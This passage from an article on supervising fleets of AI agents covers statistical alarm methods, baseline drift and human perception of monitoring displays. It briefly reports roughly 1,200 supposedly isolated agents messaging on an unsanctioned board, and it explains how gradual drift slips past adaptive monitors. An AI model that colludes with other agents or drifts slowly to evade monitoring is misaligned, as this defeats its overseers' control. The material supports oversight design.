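| A, started an hour ago | 60 | 3 | 5.0% | 7.4% |
| B, has run all week | 2,400 | 84 | 3.5% | 2.9% |

B's 84 refusals are more than five standard deviations above the 48 expected. A's 3 refusals are much less unusual, because a normal agent has 3 or more in about 12% of hours. A list sorted by refusal rate would still put A at the top.

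Funnel plots let hospitals compare death rates without ranking the hospitals in league tables. *Funnel plots for institutional comparison*, a letter to a medical journal, objects to plotting the number of events on a square-root scale because this obscures the rates. A funnel plot of agents should likewise show the rate itself on its vertical axis.

The harder problem is that hospitals treat different patients. A hospital with many elderly patients, to use an example from *Funnel Plots for Indirectly-standardised ratios*, will have more deaths than one with younger patients even if its care is just as good. Statisticians adjust for such differences but can't remove them all. According to REF's *Methods for Comparing Clinical Outcomes across Institutions*, a British case study of this research, the leftover differences make the funnel stop narrowing as volume grows.

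One way to allow for them is to add the natural spread between normal units, τ, to the formula:

p ± 3√(p(1 − p)/n + τ²)

If the refusal rates of normal agents have a standard deviation (τ) of half a percentage point, B's upper limit rises from 2.9% to 3.7% and B is no longer an outlier. So whether B counts as an outlier depends on an estimate of how much normal agents vary. If the limits leave out τ, any agent that differs from the others will fall outside them after enough actions, even if the difference is too small to matter.

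### Testing fifty agents at once

A false alarm rate that looks low for one agent adds up across a fleet. At 0.70% an hour per agent, at least one of the 50 agents will be falsely flagged in about 30% of hours. If the software also tracks nine other rates for each agent, it makes 500 comparisons an hour.

The traditional Bonferroni correction divides the acceptable chance of any false flag by the number of comparisons, and the software flags only agents whose p-values fall below the result. An agent's p-value is the chance that a normal agent would show a count at least as high. With 50 comparisons, keeping the chance of any false flag in the fleet below 10% requires a threshold of 0.1/50 = 0.002, which misses many real changes.

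Benjamini and Hochberg (1995), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, proposed controlling a different quantity, the expected share of flags that are false. Their procedure sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest rank i for which

p(i) ≤ (i/m) × q

where q is the acceptable share. It flags that agent and every agent above it in the list. Suppose that q is 10% and the five smallest p-values among the 50 agents are these:

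| Rank | p-value | Benjamini–Hochberg cutoff | Bonferroni cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0004 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| 2 | 0.0017 | 0.004 | 0.002 |
| 3 | 0.0031 | 0.006 | 0.002 |
| 4 | 0.0072 | 0.008 | 0.002 |
| 5 | 0.0130 | 0.010 | 0.002 |

If no later p-value meets its cutoff, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure flags four agents and Bonferroni's correction flags two. In Benjamini and Hochberg's own example, a trial of heart-attack treatments with 15 comparisons, nine p-values were below the usual 0.05. Three of them still counted as significant after Bonferroni's correction, and the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure added a fourth, the reduction in deaths.

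The original proof assumes that the tests are independent, but agents that share a model or a server are not. Later work extended the proof to some kinds of positive correlation. The 10% is also an average over all checks, including those that raise no flag. Suppose the software checks the fleet 100 times and a real anomaly is present only once. Up to 10% of the other 99 checks may produce a false flag, so the supervisor could see ten false flags and one real one. About 90% of the flags would then be false, even though the procedure was working as promised.

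### Weak signals spread over many agents

The opposite problem arises when several agents are each slightly off and none is bad enough to flag. Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures*, start from a story that the statistician John Tukey told his students. A young psychologist runs 250 tests and proudly finds 11 significant at the 5% level, until a senior colleague points out that chance alone would produce 12.5. Tukey's "higher criticism" turns the colleague's objection into a test of the whole group:

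HC = √n × (share significant − α) / √(α(1 − α))

where n is the number of tests and α is the significance level. Tukey suggested treating a value of 2 or more as a sign that something is going on.

Suppose that in one hour six of the shop's 50 agents have exactly 4 refusals and the rest have fewer. No agent reaches the limit of 5, so the hourly chart flags none of them. But a normal agent has 4 or more refusals in only 3.2% of hours, so the expected number of agents with that many is 1.6, and HC is √50 × (0.12 − 0.032)/√(0.032 × 0.968) = 3.5. Six or more agents would have that many refusals by chance in about one hour in 200.

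Donoho and Jin calculate higher criticism (HC) at many significance levels and take the largest value, so the threshold must be higher than Tukey's 2. They proved that when the number of measurements, n, is very large, this test succeeds wherever the best possible test would. If a fraction n^(−β) of the measurements is shifted upwards by √(2r ln n) standard deviations, with β between 1/2 and 3/4, the shift can be detected when r is above β − 1/2, and no test can detect it when r is below that.

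For example, 50 agents produce 10,000 hourly counts in 25 eight-hour shifts. If 40 of those counts come from a disturbed process (β = 0.6), the formula gives a smallest detectable change of 1.4 standard deviations. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure and a test based only on the most extreme count both require a change of 1.6. These figures assume normally distributed counts and very large samples, so they are only a rough guide for a fleet.

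Higher criticism can show that some agents have changed without identifying which ones. A display with one tile per agent then has no specific tile to colour, so the result belongs in a separate indicator for the whole fleet. That indicator should link to the agents that contributed most to the result and warn that some of them are probably normal.

### Averages that hide one bad agent

A fleet-wide average can hide a badly misbehaving agent, even though it is the most obvious indicator to put at the top of a dashboard. If the permission system refuses 2% of the requests from each of 49 agents and 20% of those from the fiftieth, the average refusal rate across the agents is 2.36%, barely above the normal 2%.

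| What the chart tracks | Normal refusals an hour | Upper limit | Average now |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole fleet (3,000 actions) | 60 | 83 | 70.8 |
| The fiftieth agent (60 actions) | 1.2 | 4.45 | 12 |

The fleet's rate rises from 2% to 2.36% and passes its limit in only about 6% of hours, while the agent's own chart flags the deviation in more than 99% of hours.

A fleet chart is still useful because it shows changes that individual charts miss. If every agent's rate rose from 2% to 2.8%, perhaps because somebody had changed a permission setting, each agent would pass its own limit in fewer than 3% of hours, but the fleet would pass its limit in about half of hours. But an average can stay level while two groups of agents move in opposite directions, so the display should show the highest individual deviation beside the average.

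### Where the baseline comes from

All these calculations assume a normal rate of exactly 2%, but a real team has to estimate it. Suppose the software sets each agent's limit from one shift of its own data, in which 9.6 refusals are expected. By chance, more than a third of normal agents will have 8 or fewer. The three-sigma formula then gives them a limit of 4 refusals an hour instead of 5, which raises their false alarm rate from 0.7% to 3.2%. About a quarter will have 12 or more and get a limit of 6. If such an agent's rate later doubles, the chart will flag it in 3% of hours instead of 9%.

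Pooling the records of all agents that do the same kind of work gives a steadier estimate. The textbook chapter also describes widening the limits until designers can be 90% certain of achieving the desired false alarm rate, which delays detection only slightly.

*Recursive Governance* (2026) shows how much a monitor's results can depend on how its baseline is built. In a small simulation, its monitor passed all ten normal agents and flagged all seven whose behaviour the researchers had made drift. When the baseline was instead built by splitting each agent's normal data in half, three of the same normal agents exceeded their thresholds. The first baseline's perfect result is also less impressive because the drift was large, at 3.3 to 8.3 times the threshold.

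What counts as normal also depends on the task. Suppose the permission system normally refuses 1% of actions when an agent edits web pages and 5% when it migrates a database. An agent that switches from editing to migration will seem to have gone wrong. The software can avoid this by calculating the expected number of refusals from the work the agent did. For an hour with 40 editing actions and 20 migration actions, that is 40 × 0.01 + 20 × 0.05 = 1.4 refusals. The software should take the kind of task from the supervisor's assignment rather than the agent's description, because an agent that has started doing a different job may describe its work wrongly.

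Doctors already use cumulative sums adjusted in this way. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) proposes them for tracking how often clinicians disagree with an AI judge of medical notes. It warns that a rise in disagreement could come from a change in the judge, the system it judges, or the patients. An alert should start a review of all three. The shop's alert should likewise list any recent change of task, model or permissions before the supervisor concludes that the agent is at fault.

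A single rate also leaves out most of what an agent does. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) describes a framework called MI9 that compares an agent's whole pattern of tool use with its past pattern, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence. Measured in bits, the divergence ranges from 0 for identical patterns to 1 for patterns with nothing in common. If an agent's calls shift from 70% reading, 20% editing and 10% running programs to 50%, 20% and 30%, the divergence is 0.05. To interpret that figure, a supervisor needs the software to compare it with ordinary week-to-week variation.

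### When the model behind the agents changes

A new version of the underlying model can suddenly change every agent's normal rates. The cleanest response is to keep a separate baseline for each version and restart the charts after an update. A restarted cumulative sum can begin at half its threshold instead of zero, which makes it more sensitive while the new version is unproven. In the textbook chapter's figures, this head start cuts the average time to detect a change of one standard deviation from 10.4 observations to 6.35, while the average time between false alarms falls only from 465 to 430.

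Another response is to recalculate the baseline from recent data so that it follows the agent. The military overview cites work in which adaptive monitors detected drift faster than fixed thresholds. But in *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026) found a serious weakness in a chart with adaptive limits, which largely missed an agent that turned bad gradually. They simulated five agents that answered questions and learned from one another while some of the correct answers changed. A chart with fixed limits repeatedly raised alarms over this ordinary learning. The adaptive chart mostly didn't, and it also caught an agent that turned bad abruptly.

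A baseline averaged over recent shifts can hide a slow drift. Suppose an agent's refusal rate starts at 2% and rises by 0.1 percentage points every shift, and the baseline is the average of the previous five shifts. The chart then shows the same 0.3-point difference every shift, even though the rate doubles in 20 shifts.

Helm and colleagues conjecture, but haven't proved, that no monitor can both tolerate legitimate learning and catch every slow change. Their theorems about adaptive charts assume independent observations, but the observations in their simulation weren't independent. The risk of missing slow changes is still clear enough to plan for. A team can use an adaptive baseline for daily alerts and keep a fixed one that somebody has checked and approved. If the display shows the distance between the two, the supervisor can see when "normal" has moved and ask whether there was a good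 reason.

### Signals that lie between agents

Some anomalies exist only in what agents do together. In the attack on the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unsanctioned board, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, which summarises an August report by the evaluation organisation METR. That averages only about 58 messages per agent, which could easily look normal on a chart of each agent's message count. But isolated agents should exchange no messages, so a rule that flagged the first one would have worked better than any chart.

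Most cases are less clear-cut because agents are often allowed to interact. Checking every pair of agents for suspicious similarity doesn't scale well. Fifty agents form 1,225 pairs, so a test with a false alarm rate of 0.7% would wrongly flag eight or nine pairs each time it ran.

Counting how many agents do the same rare thing at about the same time needs far fewer tests. Suppose that each agent changes a particular security setting on one day in 500. A single change is unremarkable, since some agent in the fleet will make one about every ten days. If the agents act independently, two or more will change the setting on the same day only about once in 200 days. A dozen changes on one day would almost certainly have a common cause, such as one agent copying another or all of them following the same instruction.

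The shared cause may be an ordinary fault. If a file server goes down, all 50 agents will get more refusals at once, and 50 separate charts may raise 50 alerts about one fault. To separate shared changes from individual ones, the software can subtract the fleet's change in that hour from each agent's own. The remainder shows whether an agent did worse than its peers, and the fleet chart shows the part that was subtracted. Without the fleet chart, the subtraction would hide a harmful change that all the agents shared.

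A grid with one row per agent and one column per hour can show both on one screen, with darker cells for larger deviations from the baseline. An agent that has changed produces a dark row, and a server fault produces a dark column. If a mistake passes from agent to agent, the dark cells start at different hours, but they form a recognisable staircase only if agents that hand work to one another are in neighbouring rows. The designer should order the rows by who works with whom and keep that order fixed, so that the supervisor can learn each agent's position.

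## What people can and cannot read from statistical displays

People can judge the average of many items at a glance, and they compare two values well when both are positions on the same scale. They are much worse at telling whether a noisy rate has changed, and they learn little about any single item from a glance at a crowded display. A display can therefore be calculated correctly and still mislead if the supervisor has to judge by eye something that people judge badly. The experiments in this section used spots, faces, charts and coloured balls, and none concerned AI agents.

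### A glance gives the average

Psychologists call this quick sense of a group "ensemble perception". Whitney and Yamanashi Leib (2018), in *Ensemble Perception*, define it as the visual system's ability to extract summary statistics from groups of similar objects. People can do this for size, tilt, colour, speed and even the expressions in a crowd of faces, sometimes within 50 milliseconds.

In *Seeing Sets* (Ariely, 2001), two observers viewed sets of 4 to 16 spots for half a second each. In one task, they then saw a single spot and had to say whether it was larger or smaller than the average spot in the set. They could detect a difference of about 4 to 6% when the spots had similar sizes, and 6 to 12% when the sizes varied widely. The task was no harder when the set had more spots.

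In another task, two observers saw a set of spots and then two test spots, and had to pick the test spot that had been in the set. Both did only slightly better than chance, even with sets of four, although the test spots differed in diameter by at least 18%. But they had a rough idea of the range of sizes in the set.

Averaging cancels random errors, so people should have some advantage when judging the average. To check whether this explained the results, Ariely simulated an observer who misjudged each spot at random. To match people's performance, the simulated observer needed an error of 12% per spot in the first task and 40% in the second, so cancelling errors can explain only part of the difference. The experiment had only two observers, and Whitney and Yamanashi Leib call the averaging of size somewhat controversial, but they also list many later experiments with similar results.

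Suppose each of the shop's 50 tiles contains a spot whose diameter shows how many of that agent's requests the permission system has refused. All the spots start out the same size. If every agent's refusals rise by 40%, the average diameter also rises by 40%, and a supervisor should notice easily. If one agent's refusals double, the average rises by only 2%, which is less than Ariely's observers could detect. If one agent's refusals quadruple, the average rises by 6%.

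People also don't make full use of the items on a display. Whitney and Yamanashi Leib compared 21 studies and found that people's judgements were about as precise as if they had used only the square root of the number of items shown, which is about seven tiles out of 50.

In *We see the forest, but what do we know about the trees?*, Kosovicheva suggests that ensemble perception may help explain why people feel they take in so much at once. A supervisor could glance at the wall of tiles and feel sure of having checked 50 agents, but have only a reasonably accurate impression of the average and almost no impression of any particular agent.

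### The odd item drops out of the average

When people judge the average of a group, they partly leave out extreme items, so an anomaly may not shift the perceived average enough to draw attention. Haberman and Whitney (2010) showed participants groups of 12 faces, two of which had a very different expression from the rest, and asked them to adjust another face to match the group's average. The two odd faces had little effect on their answers. According to *The Outlier Paradox*, by Epstein, Quilty-Dunn and colleagues, the odd faces didn't stand out in the display, so participants were probably not excluding them deliberately.

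Epstein and colleagues repeated the experiment with 26 students and 12 tilted lines, shown for 200 ms. Ten lines pointed in roughly the same direction, and the other two were about 72 degrees away from them. Weighting all twelve equally would have shifted the average by about 12 degrees. The students' answers were closer to the average of the ten ordinary lines, although the odd lines made the answers less accurate.

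In a further experiment, the researchers varied how long the lines stayed visible. Participants' answers were measurably biased towards the odd lines at exposures of 50 to 300 ms, but not at 500 ms. With a longer look, participants estimated the ordinary lines better and the odd lines affected their answers less.

This helps a supervisor judge how the fleet is doing as a whole, but it is dangerous when they need to find a single bad agent, because the wall can look normal to them while one agent is in serious trouble. They would still notice a red tile among grey ones, through the feature search described earlier, but a somewhat larger spot or a somewhat darker shade gets lost among tiles that already vary.

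The spread of the tiles might be a better clue to an anomaly than their average. Whitney and Yamanashi Leib describe an experiment in which people could match the variety of expressions in a crowd of up to 16 faces after seeing it for a second. Suppose 49 agents have deviation scores with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the fiftieth agent scores 5. The fleet's average rises by only 0.1, but its standard deviation grows by about 21%. It is unclear whether a supervisor would notice that increase on a wall of tiles, but software can calculate it exactly.

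People can also sense that a group has changed without knowing where. In another experiment by Haberman and Whitney, participants saw two displays of faces, and four of the faces changed expression between them. Participants did no better than chance at pointing to a face that had changed, but they could often tell which display was happier on average. Similarly, a supervisor may feel that the fleet looks worse than it did this morning but be unable to name an agent that changed. Putting this morning's tiles next to the current ones would make the comparison easier, and the supervisor can check the impression against the fleet-wide chart.

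### Comparing two values

To compare two agents, or one agent with its limit, the supervisor has to read individual values. Cleveland and McGill (1984), in *Graphical Perception*, ranked the ways a chart can show a number by how accurately they expected people to read it, from best to worst:

1. position on a common scale
2. position on separate but identical scales
3. length, direction and angle
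4. area
5. volume and curvature
6. shading and colour saturation

Two experiments tested only part of the ranking. In one, people estimated what percentage the smaller of two marked bars or segments in a bar chart was of the larger. On some charts they compared positions on one scale, and on others they compared the lengths of segments that started at different heights. In the other experiment, people made similar estimates from bar charts and pie charts. Each analysis covered 51 people.

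| What people compared | Average error, relative to position | Errors of about 16 points or more, relative to position |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 1.4 to 2.5 times as large | 5.3 times as frequent |
| Angle | about 2 times as large | 7.3 times as frequent |

In the first experiment, however, people misjudged which bar or segment was smaller only four times in about 2,500 judgements. The smaller value was never more than 83% of the larger, and closer values would presumably cause more mistakes. Still, a rough chart may be enough to show which of two agents is worse, though readers need a good scale or a printed number to judge the size of the difference.

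A later study, *An experiment in graphical perception*, again found that people judge position most accurately, followed by length, then angle and slope, and then area. The distance between the two objects being compared also affected accuracy. This is a drawback of fixed tiles, because the two agents the supervisor wants to compare may sit at opposite ends of the wall. The display could let the supervisor copy both into a small chart with a single scale.

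Cleveland and McGill also proposed putting each bar inside a frame of fixed size, which suits a tile. Under Weber's law, the smallest difference in length that people can detect is a constant share of the length. Suppose one agent passes 97% of its tests and another passes 94%. If their results are plain bars in separate tiles, the bars differ in length by about 3%, which is hard to see. If the bars are inside identical frames, the empty part of the second frame is twice as long as the empty part of the first. Cleveland and McGill illustrated this but did not measure the improvement.

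These rankings describe the average reader. Davis, Pu and colleagues (2022), in *The Risks of Ranking*, repeated the percentage task online with 109 people, who made 130,800 judgements of bar, stacked bar, pie and bubble charts. Bar charts were best on average, but 20 to 25% of participants consistently did better with another type. Among the other three types, expected differences were 1 to 1.5 percentage points between charts and 1.5 to 3 between people. So encoding values by position is a sensible default, but a team choosing between two less accurate formats should test them on its own supervisors.

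### Fifty lines, and averages from colour

On a screen 1,080 pixels high, 50 line charts of rates over time stacked in one column get about 21 pixels of height each. A horizon graph saves height by cutting the area under the line into horizontal bands, shading the higher bands darker, and laying them over one another. With two bands, it needs half the height of a line chart for the same vertical resolution.

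In *Sizing the Horizon*, Heer, Kong and Agrawala (2009) asked people to estimate the difference between marked points on two charts, and varied the charts' height and number of bands. Extra bands made the task harder. Ordinary line charts worked well when they were reasonably tall, but two-band horizon graphs worked better below roughly 24 pixels. The charts in the shop's single column are just under that height. In two columns, each chart would be about 43 pixels tall, so the supervisor could use ordinary line charts and would not have to learn a new format.

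Another choice is whether to give each agent its own chart. In *Graphical Perception of Multiple Time Series* (2010), Javed, McDonnel and Elmqvist compared shared and separate charts using up to eight lines. Separate charts generally worked better for comparing lines over a wide stretch of time, while shared charts worked better for local comparisons, where overlap mattered less. Fifty lines in one chart would overlap far more than eight, so the overview needs separate charts. A shared chart is more useful once the supervisor has chosen two or three agents to compare at a particular moment.

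Cleveland and McGill ranked colour last, based on reasoning rather than a test, but it can be a good way to show averages. Correll, Albers and colleagues (2012), in *Comparing Averages in Time Series Data*, showed participants a year of sales data and asked which month had the highest average. People did better when the daily values were shown by colour than by a line graph. The researchers' explanation is that the eye can blend the colours of an area into an average (ensemble perception), whereas a jagged line has peaks that attract attention but are a poor guide to the average. Davis and colleagues cite a separate study in which the usual ranking also failed to predict how well people compared averages.

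The best encoding therefore depends on what the supervisor wants to know. The grid of shaded cells described earlier, with a row for each agent and a column for each hour, works well for finding which agents had a bad afternoon. It works poorly for telling whether an agent had 4 refusals or 5 at three o'clock, so the exact count should appear when the supervisor selects the cell.

### Has the rate changed?

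Even a supervisor who reads every value correctly can misjudge what the values mean. In *Detecting Regime Shifts*, Massey and Wu (2005) studied this by showing participants a series of red and blue balls. The series began with draws from a mostly red urn and might later switch for good to a mostly blue one. After each ball, participants estimated the probability that the switch had happened. They knew the mix of colours in each urn and the chance of a switch, both of which the researchers varied.

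Probability theory gives a correct answer to compare with theirs. If q is the chance of a switch before each observation, and L is how many times more likely the latest observation is after a switch than before one, then

new odds = (old odds + q) / (1 − q) × L

Participants overreacted when the urns were similar and switches were rare, that is, when the signals were noisy and the process was stable. They underreacted when the urns were very different and switches were frequent. Massey and Wu attribute this to people responding mainly to the signals they see and too little to the system that produces them.

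Both mistakes are easy to make with an agent's error rate. As before, one of the shop's agents takes 60 actions an hour, and 2% of them are normally refused. The table compares a fault that doubles the rate to 4% with one that raises it to 20%.

| Refusal rate after the fault | Chance of the fault starting, per hour | What the supervisor sees | L for each hour | Probability that the rate has changed |
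|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 1 in 1,000 | 4 refusals in one hour | 5 | 0.5% |
| 4% | 1 in 1,000 | 4 refusals an hour, three hours in a row | 5 | 14% |
| 20% | 1 in 1,000 | 7 refusals in one hour | 213 | 18% |
| 20% | 1 in 10 | 7 refusals in one hour | 213 | 96% |

The second row is where overreaction is likely. Three bad hours in a row look like a clear change, and the supervisor may stop an agent that is probably healthy. (The cumulative sum with a threshold of 5 would also raise an alert in the third hour, so its alert is a reason to look at the agent, not proof that the rate has changed.)

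Supervisors are likely to underreact in the last row, which might describe a week when the team keeps changing permissions. A supervisor who waits for another bad hour to be sure lets the agent take 60 more actions when the evidence is already strong. The third and fourth rows contain the same seven refusals and differ only in how often the fault occurs.

A chart of an agent's refusals doesn't show how often its refusal rate changes. The software should calculate and print the probability that the rate has changed, or at least print how often it has changed in the past few months. For a new fleet, that frequency will be a guess. But Massey and Wu's participants misjudged the evidence even when they knew the probabilities, so a supervisor who also has to estimate them is unlikely to do better.

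### Hiding the real chart among simulated ones

Sometimes a reviewer notices a pattern that nobody told the software to look for. Suppose six neighbouring rows in yesterday's grid look dark, and the six agents hand work to one another. The reviewer can't easily calculate how likely this is to happen by chance, because they chose the pattern after seeing it and would have been just as struck by many other patterns.

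The line-up test checks whether a chart stands out from charts in which nothing is wrong. Buja, Cook and colleagues proposed it in 2009, and Wickham and colleagues described it for chart designers in *Graphical inference for infovis* (2010). Software hides the real chart among 19 simulated ones in which nothing is wrong. If someone who hasn't seen the real chart picks it as the strangest, either it is different or a 1-in-20 coincidence has occurred.

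For the six agents, the test would go like this:

1. The software simulates 19 normal shifts. For each agent and hour, it draws a number of refusals at random from the baseline for that agent's work.
2. It draws all 20 grids with the same agents in the same order and on the same colour scale, and puts the real grid in a random position.
3. A colleague who hasn't seen yesterday's grid chooses the one that looks most unusual and writes down why.
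4. The software reveals which grid was real.

If the colleague picks another grid, the dark rows may be no more striking than patterns produced by chance. If the colleague picks the real grid and writes "six dark rows together", the reviewer has a reason to open those agents' logs. The reviewer needs the written explanation because the colleague might have chosen the real grid for something unrelated to the six agents. The explanation can also become a rule that the software checks from then on.

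Asking more colleagues adds less evidence than it seems to. If three people chose independently, all three would pick the real grid by luck only once in 8,000 tests. But their choices aren't independent, because all three would tend to pick the grid from a normal shift that happened to be unusually dark. If each person gets a fresh set of 19 simulated grids and picks the darkest grid, all three will pick the real grid from a normal shift about once in 58 tests. If they all see the same 20 grids, this will happen once in 20 tests.

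The simulated grids must also go through the same selection as the real one. Suppose the reviewer looked through the last 50 shifts, all of them normal, and sent the strangest for testing. Compared with 19 unselected simulated shifts, it would be the strangest of the 20 about 72% of the time (50/69). For a fair comparison, each simulated grid should be the strangest from its own set of 50 simulated shifts.

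A similar error occurs if the simulated baseline varies less than normal agents do, because the real grid will then look different for harmless reasons. Shuffling the rows of the real grid partly avoids this, because each agent keeps its own record and only its neighbours change. Shuffling tests whether the dark rows are unusually close together, but it can't detect a problem that affects every agent equally.

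Buja and colleagues also suggested showing people only simulated charts, so that they learn what patterns can appear by chance. A new supervisor could study charts of 20 simulated normal shifts before watching a real one. Under the assumptions used earlier, a normal shift contains about three agent-hours with 5 or more refusals, so the supervisor would learn to expect a few dark cells every day.

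### Which judgements to calculate

A workable rule is that software should answer any question that somebody can state in advance and that has a number as its answer. People should use the picture to look for patterns that nobody specified, and to connect what they see with facts outside the log. For the shop, the division might look like this:

| Question | Who answers it |
|---|---|
| Has this agent's refusal rate changed? | Software, which also prints the probability |
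| Which of 50 agents is furthest from its baseline? | Software, which marks the tile |
| Is the fleet's average higher than yesterday's? | Software, although a person may notice first |
| Do the agents that deviate have something in common? | A person, looking at the grid |
| Does a known event, such as this morning's server repair, explain the pattern? | A person |
| Is an unexpected pattern more than chance? | A person who hasn't seen it, using a line-up |

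The evidence is stronger for the first half of the rule than for the second. In several experiments, people misjudged averages, outliers and changes that software can calculate exactly, but none of the experiments compared people with software at finding unexpected patterns. A language model that reads the same grid might find some of these patterns too. The reasons to keep a person there are that they may know about the server repair and that glancing at a grid takes them only a few seconds.

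## Why rare events are missed, and what reduces the misses

The person at the display has to stay ready for something that almost never happens, and people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner measured this low-prevalence effect in 2005 with a simulated baggage-screening task. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did (reported in Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota, 2025, *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*). Radiologists and airport screeners show the effect too.

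Real anomalies are often much rarer than 1%. In North American breast screening, three or four women in every 1,000 have cancer (Wolfe, 2016, *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*). The shop's assumed rate is one harmful action in 10,000. Research by Mitroff and Biggs suggests that hit rates fall with the logarithm of prevalence, so each tenfold drop in prevalence lowers the hit rate by about the same amount.

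If the 2005 figures lie on such a line, each tenfold drop in how often targets appear adds about 14 percentage points to the miss rate. A supervisor would miss about 57% of the harmful actions when judging single actions, but about 21% when judging each agent's whole shift, because about one shift in 21 contains a harmful action. This is a rough extrapolation from a different task, but it suggests roughly how many misses a team could avoid by having people judge whole shifts.

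### Rarity and time on watch

A separate problem is that people get worse at detecting rare events the longer they watch, which is called the vigilance decrement. To find out why radar operators missed submarines, Norman Mackworth asked people in 1948 to watch a pointer step around a blank clock face for two hours and report the rare occasions when it jumped twice the usual distance. They missed about 16% of these jumps in the first half hour and about 26% in the second.

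Reviewers have disagreed about why people miss rare events. The older view was that monotony leaves them under-stimulated, but Warm, Parasuraman and Matthews argued in 2008 that keeping watch is stressful and takes hard mental work.

The low-prevalence effect depends on how rare the targets are, whereas the vigilance decrement depends on how long the person has been watching. A well-rested person can therefore show the low-prevalence effect in the first few minutes. The tasks used to study the two effects usually differ as well. Wolfe points out that signals in vigilance experiments are brief, while a screening image stays in view until the viewer decides. *XRIndex*, a paper on a selection test for baggage screeners, cites the suggestion that rarity affects performance through different mechanisms in the two kinds of task.

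A scrolling feed of agents' actions shows each anomaly only briefly, so a supervisor whose attention lapses for a minute can miss it. If the display instead keeps a mark on the agent's tile until somebody has looked at it, the supervisor can still find the anomaly afterwards. This should relieve much of the vigilance problem for anomalies that software can mark, but the supervisor may still look at the mark and wrongly dismiss it.

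### Demanding more evidence

The best-supported explanation of the low-prevalence effect is that people require more evidence before reporting a target when targets are rare. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each was between a condition in which 1 to 30% of trials contained a target and one in which 40 to 60% did.

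The criterion was 1.80 standard deviations stricter when targets were rare. If criteria follow a bell curve, the typical person searching for rare targets required more evidence than about 96% of those searching for common ones. Sensitivity differed by only 0.13 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance. Larger differences in prevalence were associated with larger shifts in the criterion, and the researchers found no reliable difference between professionals and novices.

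The direction of the shift is more certain than its size. Smaller studies reported larger shifts. This can happen when striking results are easier to publish, but the researchers think differences between the tasks are a more likely reason. They had usable data for fewer than half of the roughly 140 comparisons that met their criteria. Few of the experiments used a prevalence below 1%, so most of the evidence comes from rates higher than the shop's.

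A stricter criterion can be reasonable. If a missed anomaly and an unnecessary check are equally bad, supervisors should demand more evidence as anomalies become rarer. With 20 normal records for every bad one, a neutral criterion is best only if a miss is 20 times as bad as an unnecessary check. Missing a deleted customer database is surely far worse than that, so a supervisor who becomes strict because most days are quiet is making a serious mistake. Telling supervisors how many unnecessary checks the organisation will accept for each anomaly they catch would help.

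### Giving up the search early

Wolfe and Van Wert proposed in 2010 that rarity also makes people stop searching sooner. People answer "no target" faster when targets are rare, and *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reviews eye-tracking research in which people looked at fewer objects per image as prevalence fell. In an experiment by Peltier and Becker with 10% prevalence, people had never looked at 76% of the targets they missed.

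Stopping early also makes people look stricter, because it lowers both hits and false alarms. Suppose a reviewer would flag 90% of bad sessions and 10% of normal ones after reading them in full. If the reviewer reads only a random three-quarters of each session, those rates fall to about 68% and 7.5%. The measured criterion rises from 0 to 0.5, but sensitivity (d′) also falls, from 2.6 to 1.9. Since Caruso and colleagues found no reliable loss of sensitivity, early stopping is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

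### Displays that never stop

People watching a live display don't answer "no target" and move on to the next image, so the low-prevalence effect should be smaller there if early stopping causes most of the misses. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2024), in *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect*, tested this prediction with 193 people online. Each searched for a T or an L among similar shapes, with 24 items on the screen.

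One group saw a series of still displays for 6 seconds each. The other watched the shapes drift across the screen for 24 minutes and pressed a key on seeing a target. In each group, some people had a target in 40% of the 6-second periods and others in 10%. The reported averages imply these hit rates:

| Display | Target in 40% of periods | Target in 10% of periods |
|---|---|---|
| Still | 54% | 50% |
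| Moving | 43% | 37% |

The effect was about as large in the moving display, even though there was no search to abandon. A second experiment, in which people looked for a common and a rare target at once, gave similar results. People watching moving displays raised far fewer false alarms (1.6% compared with 18.7% in the first experiment), so their lower hit rate may mean they were stricter about reporting targets rather than worse at telling them from other shapes.

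The researchers explain the result with an activation threshold, the minimum priority (as in the Guided Search model) that an item needs before it gets a closer look. If rarity raises that threshold, more targets go unexamined whether or not the person can stop searching. They inferred the threshold from people's responses rather than measuring it directly. They also didn't track eye movements, so some participants may simply have looked away.

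Most of the targets people detected in the moving display were near the upper middle of the screen. They seem to have kept their eyes there and judged whatever drifted past. That habit would cause more misses on a wall of fixed tiles, because an agent in the bottom corner would never move to where people are looking. This is another modest reason to put the agents that can do the most damage in the top row.

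Two other experiments described in the 2024 paper are closer to a display of fixed tiles that change colour. Chan and Chan found a strong low-prevalence effect when items stayed in place and gradually changed colour. Muhl-Richardson and colleagues found no effect of prevalence on accuracy in a similar task, but suspected that targets had been present for too little of the time in both conditions.

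### Mind wandering

A quiet display also gives people time to think about something else. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026), 60 people each searched 1,420 displays for a coloured T among Ls. The target appeared in 10% of displays for one group and 50% for the other. After a quarter of the displays, participants reported whether they had been thinking about the search or something else.

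Participants missed more targets when their minds had wandered. On displays that contained a target, the group with rare targets also reported more wandering. Once the statistical models included mind wandering, adding how often targets appeared hardly improved the predictions of who would miss a target.

The paper's title overstates its conclusion. Some of the models that included a direct effect of prevalence did almost as well, and the researchers think one probably exists. They didn't control when people's minds wandered, so something else, such as tiredness, could have caused both the wandering and the misses. People also answered "no target" more slowly when their minds had wandered, whereas they answer faster when targets are rare, so mind wandering can't explain why people give up early.

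### Which explanation fits a supervisor of agents

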